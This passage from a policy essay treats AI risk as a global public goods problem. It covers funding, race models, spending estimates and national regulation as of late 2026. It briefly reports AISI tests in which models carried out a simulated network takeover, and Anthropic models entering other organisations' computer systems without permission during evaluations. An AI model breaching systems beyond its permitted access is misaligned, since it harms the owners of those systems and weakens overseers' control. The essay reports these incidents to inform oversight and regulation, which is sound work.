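| Global Fund | Gives grants against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria | More than $65 billion invested since 2002 |
| Green Climate Fund | Finances emissions cuts and adaptation in developing countries | More than $19 billion approved, or nearly $79 billion with money from others |
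| International Finance Facility for Immunisation | Sells bonds that donors' future aid will repay, so that the money is available for vaccines now | $9.7 billion raised |
| Pandemic Fund | Gives grants for preparedness | $2.1 billion committed |
| Tropical Forests Forever Facility | Pays countries to keep their rainforests standing | About $5.5 billion announced; it aims for $100 billion |

The WHO and the World Bank estimated the funding gap for a single year at $10.5 billion, and the Pandemic Fund's total since it began is about a fifth of that. In 2020, the organisers of a joint effort to supply COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines initially asked for $38.1 billion and received less than half.

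Much of the money comes from aid budgets, which are shrinking. Club de Madrid puts official aid at about $214 billion a year. Aid fell by 9 per cent in 2024, and the OECD projected a further fall of 9 to 17 per cent in 2025. In 2025 the United States ended 80 per cent of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID. France, Germany and Britain are also cutting aid, and Britain has announced a smaller contribution to the Pandemic Fund. Private investors have not filled the gap. Schemes that use public money to reduce investors' risks raised only $18 billion in concessional capital for developing countries in 2024, less than the year before.

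A proposal called Global Public Investment would replace the division between donors and recipients. Every country would pay according to its capacity and benefit according to its need, and all countries would share in the decisions. The proposal could bring in middle-income countries that now give little, and an agreed scale would make it obvious which countries were paying less than their share. Simon Reid-Henry of the Global Public Investment Network, which promotes the idea, led the group that produced Club de Madrid's brief.

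Setting contributions by a scale does not ensure that countries pay them. UN dues already depend largely on national income, and members have often fallen behind. A fund might encourage countries to pay by offering them a vote that it can withhold if they don't. Under the UN Charter, a member can lose its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach two years' dues.

### Market size, measurement and the cost of punishing

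Penalties work best when the countries imposing them control something outsiders cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a large market, access to dollars or a scarce product like advanced computer chips. Steelmakers that lose sales in Europe can look for buyers in Asia, but a bank that loses access to dollars has few alternatives. A small club has little to withhold, which is why Nordhaus's $100 club remains small even with high tariffs. The United States is hard to penalise because most countries need its market more than it needs theirs.

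Members also have to be able to detect the conduct they penalise. The EU cannot inspect every foreign steelworks, so it puts the burden of proof on the exporter. If a company doesn't supply emissions data checked by an approved verifier, the EU uses an estimate for the company's country and industry and adds a mark-up. This gives companies with cleaner factories a reason to provide the data. The system works because the goods have to cross a border, where officials can demand documents. Customs checks can't detect a concealed disease outbreak in this way, and the travel bans on South Africa penalised its government for revealing an outbreak.

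Payments depend on measurement too. Satellites can show whether a forest is still standing, but paying for a reduction in pollution requires an estimate of how much pollution there would have been without the payment. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in China, India and elsewhere earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas produced as waste when they made a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories appear to have made more refrigerant just to have more waste to destroy. The EU stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

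Even a large club that can measure emissions accurately has to be willing to impose its penalties. In Nordhaus's model this is easy, because tariffs enrich the countries that charge them. But Financial Express' *Why Piyush Goyal says EU's carbon rules could make European industries uncompetitive* (2026) reports that Goyal, India's commerce minister, argues the European carbon charge will raise the cost of Europe's ports, roads and pipelines. Goyal speaks for the exporters who would pay the charge, but European builders will probably bear part of the cost. Retaliation would add to that cost and fall unevenly. If the United States put tariffs on European cars, Germany would suffer more than Greece and have more reason to ask for a weaker carbon charge. All members benefit when a penalty brings in another country, so each would prefer the others to bear the cost of imposing it.

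## Which parts of AI risk are global public goods problems

In September 2024, AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and agreed that the global nature of AI's risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". The group included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels) reproduces their recommendations. They wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together and prepare for emergencies. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, such as copying themselves autonomously or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Independent funds for safety and verification research would grow to a third of spending on AI research and development.

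People who apply the phrase "global public good" to AI mean different things by it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) compares the Venice statement with three others from the same year. The Venice statement used the term for a set of technical safety measures. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed during the UN General Assembly, used it for scientific knowledge about AI and for AI itself. A Chinese report applied it to the ability to govern AI, and a UN advisory body applied it to several things, including pooled research and help for poorer countries. A government can therefore endorse the phrase because it wants cheaper access to AI, without accepting any safety measure.

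In 2016, Wulfsohn applied Barrett's five types of global public good to superintelligence. Wulfsohn classed the technical problem of controlling such a system as a single best effort, because one country could solve it for everybody. But the country that built the system first might use it to benefit only itself or its rulers, and preventing that would take mutual restraint. If governments expected no restraint from their rivals, they might race to be first and neglect the technical problem. Wulfsohn imagined governments leading AI development. In practice companies lead it, so a government that promises restraint also has to control its own companies.

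### Sorting the parts

Measures to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI include several kinds of good.

| Part | Rival? | Can suppliers exclude non-payers? | Who benefits | How efforts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | No | Only while it stays secret or patented | Potentially everyone | Best shot |
| Safe practice by developers of frontier AI, the most capable models | No | No | Everyone, for the worst accidents | Close to weakest link |
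| Restraint in a race | No | No | Everyone | Mutual restraint |
| Finding and fixing flaws that attackers could use | No | Only by withholding the fix | Users of the same software, in any country | Best shot |
| Installing the fixes and guarding networks | Mostly | Yes | Mainly the owner, with some spillovers | Each owner protects itself |
| Reliability that customers notice | No | Yes | Paying customers | A club good |
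| Computing power and skilled staff | Yes | Yes | Whoever owns or employs them | Private goods |

Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, funding and talent are rival and excludable. An international fund for safety research would therefore have to bid against AI companies for chips and staff.

Customers will pay for AI safety that protects them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on an AI model and bear costs when it behaves unsafely. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, so its developer invests in safety to earn the higher fee. Competition among the businesses generally increases this investment. But customers have little reason to pay for safety that protects somebody else. A bank will pay extra for a model that does not leak its clients' data, but not for one that is less likely to help a stranger attack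 a foreign hospital. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

Safe practice is close to a weakest-link good if one developer's mistake could cause a worldwide disaster. Suppose one developer has a 20 per cent chance of causing such a disaster and two others have a 1 per cent chance each, so that the total risk is 21.6 per cent. Halving the first developer's risk reduces the total to 11.8 per cent, while eliminating the risk from the other two reduces it only to 20 per cent. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, models the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a coordination game.

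The weakest link in disease control often needs money for laboratories, but only a handful of companies, all of them rich, can build frontier AI models, so a careless one needs rules more than aid. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could weaken the accountability of these companies and their governments, because a responsibility that everyone shares is easy to neglect. The number of developers could also grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as a human across most tasks. Most of these projects were far from the frontier, but cheaper computing could allow more of them to build models that are dangerous today.

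### Research that also makes AI more capable

A published safety method, like a published vaccine recipe, is a public good, but it only helps if others use it. The largest developers gain enough from safer products to pay for some safety research themselves, which makes them a privileged group for that research.

Much safety research also makes AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They think some safety work, such as tests for dangerous behaviour, tools that detect harmful content, plans for responding to accidents, and shutdown mechanisms, can be separated from capability work. Other safety work is hard to separate, such as making systems more reliable, getting them to pursue the goals their developers intend, and finding ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check.

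A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. In 2022, the technique helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success intensified competition among AI companies.

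This entanglement gives companies a commercial reason to do such research, so they do more of it than they would if it were a pure public good. It also gives them a reason to keep the results secret, because publishing them helps rivals. Sharing separable work, such as a plan for responding to accidents, would do a company little harm, but companies earn little from producing it. International funding would therefore do the most good for separable work.

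A fund would have trouble telling the two apart. Blomquist and colleagues use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as an example of both. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which companies describe advances in capability as safety work. A fund that accepted such descriptions would pay for faster development.

### Misuse across borders

An attacker can use AI to attack computers in another country. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures how well AI models could carry out such attacks. One of its tests requires a model to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

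The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. AISI regards such abilities as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer cannot avoid them just by leaving hacking out of a model's training, and a company that withholds a model delays the spread of the ability only until a competitor catches up.

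That may not take long. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

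Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can download and run it. Users can remove the safeguards, and no government can recall the copies. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's tests of cyber capability, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that its measurements do not show whether open-weight models will match the large advances of spring 2026. If they do, a government that controls its own companies will gain only time to strengthen its defences. But a free model is itself a global public good, and restricting these models would also deprive the people who download them, most of whom mean no harm.

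Keeping a model's weights private offers limited protection too. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that security at OpenAI and Anthropic was at or slightly below the third level of RAND's five-level scale. Companies at that level can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first and are withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The US National Security Agency called such discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. People in every country rely on much the same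 cryptography, so a method of breaking it would endanger them all, wherever it was discovered.

Part of the remedy here is a global public good that already exists. NIST, the American standards agency, has published new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the weaknesses do not affect them. Any government or company can adopt these standards without knowing what the two companies found. Each has to pay for its own switch and gets most of the benefit, though a bank that switches late also endangers the customers and other banks that exchange data with it.

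Getting laboratories to hold back research was harder. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies answered in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that other countries have laboratories too. Their argument is reasonable, since two companies had made the discovery independently, but every laboratory in the world could use the same argument to justify continuing.

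### A race between two states

States might also race to build more capable AI, even if each would prefer that neither did. Suppose two states can each develop AI cautiously or quickly. A state that goes fast takes 3 units of wealth and influence from the other. It also adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each state would lose 20 units, an average loss of 2 each. If both go fast, the transfers cancel out and the chance of disaster is about 20 per cent.

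| | If a disaster costs each state 20 | If a disaster costs each state 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 0 each | 0 each |
| One goes fast | 1 for the fast state, −5 for the cautious one | −1 for the fast state, −7 for the cautious one |
| Both go fast | −4 each | −8 each |

If each state would lose 20 in a disaster, going fast is better by 1 whatever the other state does, so both go fast and each ends up with −4. A treaty that kept both cautious would leave each 4 better off, but either could then gain 1 by cheating. If each would lose 40, caution is better by 1 whatever the other state does, so both are cautious without a treaty. The better choice changes when the loss, multiplied by the chance of disaster that a state adds by going fast, equals 3. With a loss of 20, a state would also choose caution if it thought going fast raised the chance of disaster by more than 15 percentage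 points.

The case for a treaty therefore depends on what governments believe about the size of the risk. A treaty could help if they believe the risk is small but real, because they will then race. If they believe it is large enough, each will hold back out of self-interest.

Governments may also disagree about how much they would lose in a disaster. Suppose one thinks it would lose 40 and the other thinks it would lose 20. The first is cautious and the second goes fast. By its own estimate, the second gains 1 from going fast, so it has no reason to sign a treaty that offers it only the caution its rival already practises. But the first expects to lose 7 as a result, so it could offer the second more than 1 in trade or technology to slow down. It could also try to persuade the second that the danger is greater.

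Competition for power makes the race worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ (psi) measures how much the state minds its rival's strength. In the example, ψ is 1, because one state's gain is the other's loss. If ψ were 0, a state that went fast would gain 3 without taking anything from its rival, but it would still impose a risk worth 2 on that rival. If both went fast, each would end up with −1. The shared risk alone can therefore cause the problem, even between states that wish each other well.

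### What the race models add

The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article), predates the current competition. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

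Suppose no team knows how capable any of them is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = µ/(en)

or when s reaches its maximum of 1. The formula and its counterparts for better-informed teams give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1.

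| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams, more enmity and more information about rivals' progress usually increase the danger. A team that learns it is behind has a reason to take risks to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people losing a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which teams in the Armstrong model cannot do because they choose only once.

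When competitors can respond to each other, information about each other's progress can make them safer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that continually adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may end both companies' profits. The companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can pace themselves. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects of the other. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a company can gain a larger lead before its rival notices.

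The middle case appears in the two-state example if the risks are larger. Suppose each state that goes fast has an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, in which both states lose 10. A state that goes fast while its rival is cautious then has an expected net loss of 2. But if the rival is going fast, joining it raises the chance of disaster only from 50 to 75 per cent. This adds 2.5 to the state's expected loss, but the state regains the 3 units it was losing to the rival. Each state therefore prefers caution only if the other is cautious. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds the same pattern among companies when the risk is high relative to profits. This too is a coordination game, so it is easier to make a treaty work than in a prisoners' dilemma.

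In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled these possibilities for two states of unequal capability. They assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Both states pause if their governments fear a loss of control enough, but with less fear they race when their capabilities are nearly equal. In another case, the leader pauses out of caution while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

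Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because the perceived danger is rising. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on what governments believe, and a government may discount a danger that its scientists and voters fear.

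### Do developers already bear the risk?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate jobs, argued in May 2025 that AI developers do not face a collective-action problem. Barnett was commenting on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, an essay in favour of holding back. A developer whose AI destroys the world dies with everyone else, unlike a factory owner who dumps waste on people downstream. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and new medicines, would also be widely shared. On this view, companies already weigh much the same risks and benefits as society would. They build AI quickly because they think the risk is worth taking, and people who want them to slow down disagree with them about the facts.

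If the benefits of going fast are shared as widely as the risks, the choice that is best for each state is also best for both. Suppose going fast gave both states 3 units, perhaps through new medicines, instead of taking 3 from one, and carried a 10 percent chance of disaster. If each state would lose 20 in a disaster, going fast would leave both better off by 1 on average. If each would lose 40, it would leave both worse off by 1. In either case a treaty would add nothing and could even do harm.

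But companies and states also compete for gains that only one of them can have. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the Armstrong model, replied that a slight lead can decide whether a company makes huge profits or goes bankrupt and, among states, who holds power. A developer weighs that prize against the risk it adds to the risk its competitors already create. Shulman also argued, in the thread under *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, that governments would need to be much more convinced of the danger to hold back against a foreign rival than to restrain their own companies when there was no such rival. In the two-state example, a state without a rival has nobody to take 3 units from, so even a small risk would justify caution.

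Barnett accepted that competition leads companies to take somewhat more risk, but doubted that the best pace for society is much slower than the present one. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure the difference between the pace companies choose and the pace that is best for society. In the paper's scenario, three companies develop AI from a system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' prospects, but reaching the final stage early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

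| Conditions | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies still race, but each counts the risk it imposes on the others | About 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps a company win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, companies race even when they share the danger, mostly because of the prize. But the figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75 per cent from a published scenario and chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the companies would devote half their computing power to research. The model therefore shows that a large prize can outweigh a shared danger, but not that the real prize is that large.

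Gan also finds that safety rules lose some of their effect without a limit on speed, because companies respond by racing harder. If every company had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent. If one company alone slowed to the pace a common rule would set, its competitors would slow only part of the way, so the world would get much less protection than if the rule bound them all.

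The same problem arises between countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a country six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. A pause by the leader alone therefore gains limited time. Some domestic rules lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's, because they slow the leader just when its rival can catch up. This resembles carbon leakage, which weakens one country's emissions cuts.

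Barnett argued that if companies really wanted everyone to slow down and raced only because of competition, they would lobby for limits on all of them. In May 2025, Barnett knew of no such lobbying. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. By Barnett's test, these statements are evidence of a collective-action problem. The evidence is not conclusive, because critics warn that government limits could protect the leading companies from new competitors, which would give those companies another reason to ask for limits.

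An agreement among the leading developers or their governments would still leave out most of the people at risk. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' expected gains and does not count losses to everyone else. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, have only about a fifth of the world's people. If the two governments chose the pace that suited them both, they could accept a risk that the other four-fifths would refuse.

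## What national regulators can do about AI risk alone

The United States and China could regulate most frontier AI developers without a treaty. The European Commission says that "a handful of companies" make the general-purpose models that pose the widest risks. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

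A government can inspect, fine and shut down a company on its territory. No international body has these powers over AI. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the American government took a frontier model off the world market by executive action in June 2026.

Domestic law can also be faster to make than a treaty. California enacted a frontier AI law in autumn 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Pandemic Agreement took more than three years to negotiate, and states still cannot sign it. The European Union, which has to reconcile 27 countries, was slower than California. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

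A national law also specifies who must do what, and voters can punish a government that enforces it badly. Appeals to the whole world tend to be vaguer. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Görgen objects that the statement called for everyone to act immediately but gave no one a specific obligation.

### The American case against global governance

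The American government rejects global governance of AI altogether. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave its reasons in New Delhi in February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and "so it must be local". In his view, international efforts are either symbolic or take away countries' self-determination. He added that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely.

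The argument for local control works well for many uses of AI. If France bans chatbots from marking school essays, nobody in Kenya is worse off, so under the principle of subsidiarity the decision belongs to France. The argument works badly for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the victims could live anywhere. The warning about tyranny is reasonable, but a national government that controls powerful AI companies could abuse that control too. Kratsios was also promoting American exports, since he used the same speech to announce American programmes to help developing countries pay for American AI.

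A simpler explanation, from the British research institute Chatham House, is that the United States has no incentive to restrict AI companies by treaty because many of the largest are American and it can regulate them by domestic law whenever it chooses. That holds for limits on American companies, but a treaty could also restrict Chinese companies. American law can restrict those only indirectly, for instance by controlling chip exports.

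### Does a large state gain enough to act alone?

A government that considers only its own citizens may still have good reason to spend heavily on preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution rules. They consider a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and count only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

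| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe | At least 5 in 9 |
| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life, the lowest official figure | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost of the programme | Less than $400 billion |

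The result depends on the first row, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley start from published estimates, mostly Toby Ord's, which imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. To achieve the reduction in the first row, the programme would have to remove about a twentieth of that risk. They think a fall of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, but the programme would break even with a fall of about 0.06 points.

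Shulman and Thornley list about $320 billion of specific costs, of which nearly $300 billion is for biological threats and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On their assumptions, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by one in 65,000, so someone who thinks the danger from AI is small could still support it. But the calculation covers only research and policy work, not what the United States would lose if it slowed AI development.

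Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, looks at AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and arrives at far larger sums. Jones begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output to limit a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

In Jones's model, a country faces a single chance of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then, it chooses what share of its income, s, to spend on reducing that chance. The best share satisfies

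s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life, measured in years of consumption, is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and each person consumes $56,000 a year. With a risk of 1 per cent and a cautious guess of 0.01 for effectiveness, the product of the three is 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income.

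Jones's main scenario assumes that spending is more effective at reducing the risk. The initial risk is still 1 per cent, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending equal to a full year's output would eliminate half of that avoidable risk. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 per cent of its output every year, several times what the United States spends on defence, to lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This calculation places no value on future generations.

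Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 per cent and was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs. In 33.1 per cent of them, it was best for the country to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

Nobody has measured how much safety such sums would buy, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for setting a budget. For a state acting alone, the most important assumption is how much of the risk its own spending can eliminate. If that share is 20 per cent instead of 50, the best level of spending falls from 15.8 per cent of output to 5.9 per cent. If the share is 10 per cent, the best level is zero. The case for acting alone therefore weakens as more of the danger comes from abroad rather than from a country's own developers.

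Small countries have much less reason to pay. A country with a tenth of America's population would gain about $65 billion from Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme, even if it valued lives as highly as the United States does. Even the United States would not pay for every worthwhile measure alone. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points, which would be worthwhile only for a group of countries that shared the cost.

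### Rules in late 2026

Governments require much less than these estimates could justify. Most of the rules for frontier developers make them document their safety practices and report incidents.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data; for the most advanced models, also address risks of large-scale harm | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
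| China's measures on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register the algorithm before offering the public a service that could sway opinion | Since August 2023 |
| California | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Similar duties | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Audits from 2028 |
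| White House accord (voluntary) | Set up internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and oversight by the board | First deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |

The EU has the broadest powers on paper. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of the most advanced models must address "large-scale harm", which includes biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

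The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions in late August 2026. It asked some of the world's most advanced developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It also sent questions to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

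The Office has 145 staff, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in its compliance team (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It also faces pressure from Washington. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Any large fine on an American AI company could therefore start a trade dispute.

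The EU has delayed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products the EU already regulates. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The rules that matter most for catastrophic risk are therefore in force.

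China's measures mainly regulate what chatbots may tell the public. Officials can order a company to correct or suspend a service. But the measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, and one of those could be dangerous.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, and expressly rules out a licensing requirement, as Tanner and colleagues report. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six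 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will keep those models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

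The accord is easy to satisfy. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company can choose a lenient auditor. Before 2008, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high grades to many that later failed. Still, the deadlines are public, and a company that missed one would find it harder to argue that it needs no regulation.

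American states have gone further than the federal government. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 applies to frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*). California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet some of their duties under state law by following equivalent federal standards, if Congress or a federal agency writes any (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

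The state laws may not last. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its own AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court had ruled. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, though one of its two sponsors now wants it to allow stricter state laws.

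### Proposals for an American regulator

Görgen describes plans for stronger national oversight that two heads of AI companies proposed in the summer of 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic based his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines may fly them. Independent testers would examine every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the ability to automate AI research. The government could block a model's release and fine a company in proportion to its revenue.

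Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. AI companies would fund a similar body and send it their frontier models up to 30 days before release. They would do this voluntarily at first, and the law would require it once the process had been shown to work.

An industry body could start quickly and pay enough to hire experts whom government agencies struggle to attract, but it would depend on money from the companies it judged. Amodei's plan is stronger because a public authority could block a model's release. That authority would have to decide which test results justify blocking a release, and there is less agreement on how to test AI for loss of control than on how to test an aircraft wing.

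Testing models before release comes too late to prevent some accidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during evaluations, according to Infosecurity Magazine. To prevent these, a regulator would have to oversee how companies train and test their models, as well as what they sell.

### Outside a regulator's reach

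A government has power over a developer that works on its territory or wants to sell there. The EU relies mostly on controlling access to its market. It can keep an American model out of Europe, but it cannot stop the company from training that model in Texas or using it only in-house. It also cannot stop a criminal elsewhere from using the model to attack a European hospital, and no regulator can recall a model once its weights have been released.

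Developers might also move to places with laxer rules. Banks shifted some of their risk abroad when their home countries tightened the rules, and a trained model is easier to move than a bank's business. The data centres that train frontier models are much harder to move, because they need vast amounts of electricity and advanced chips. Rules on sales would also still apply to developers that move, so a company that left Paris for Dubai would have to obey the AI Act to sell in the EU. Developers are most likely to leave because of limits on development itself, such as a cap on the computing power used for training, since these bind only developers inside the country.

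Governments may weaken their rules for fear that companies will leave, even if few would. According to Chatham House, France and Germany cited competitiveness when they lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

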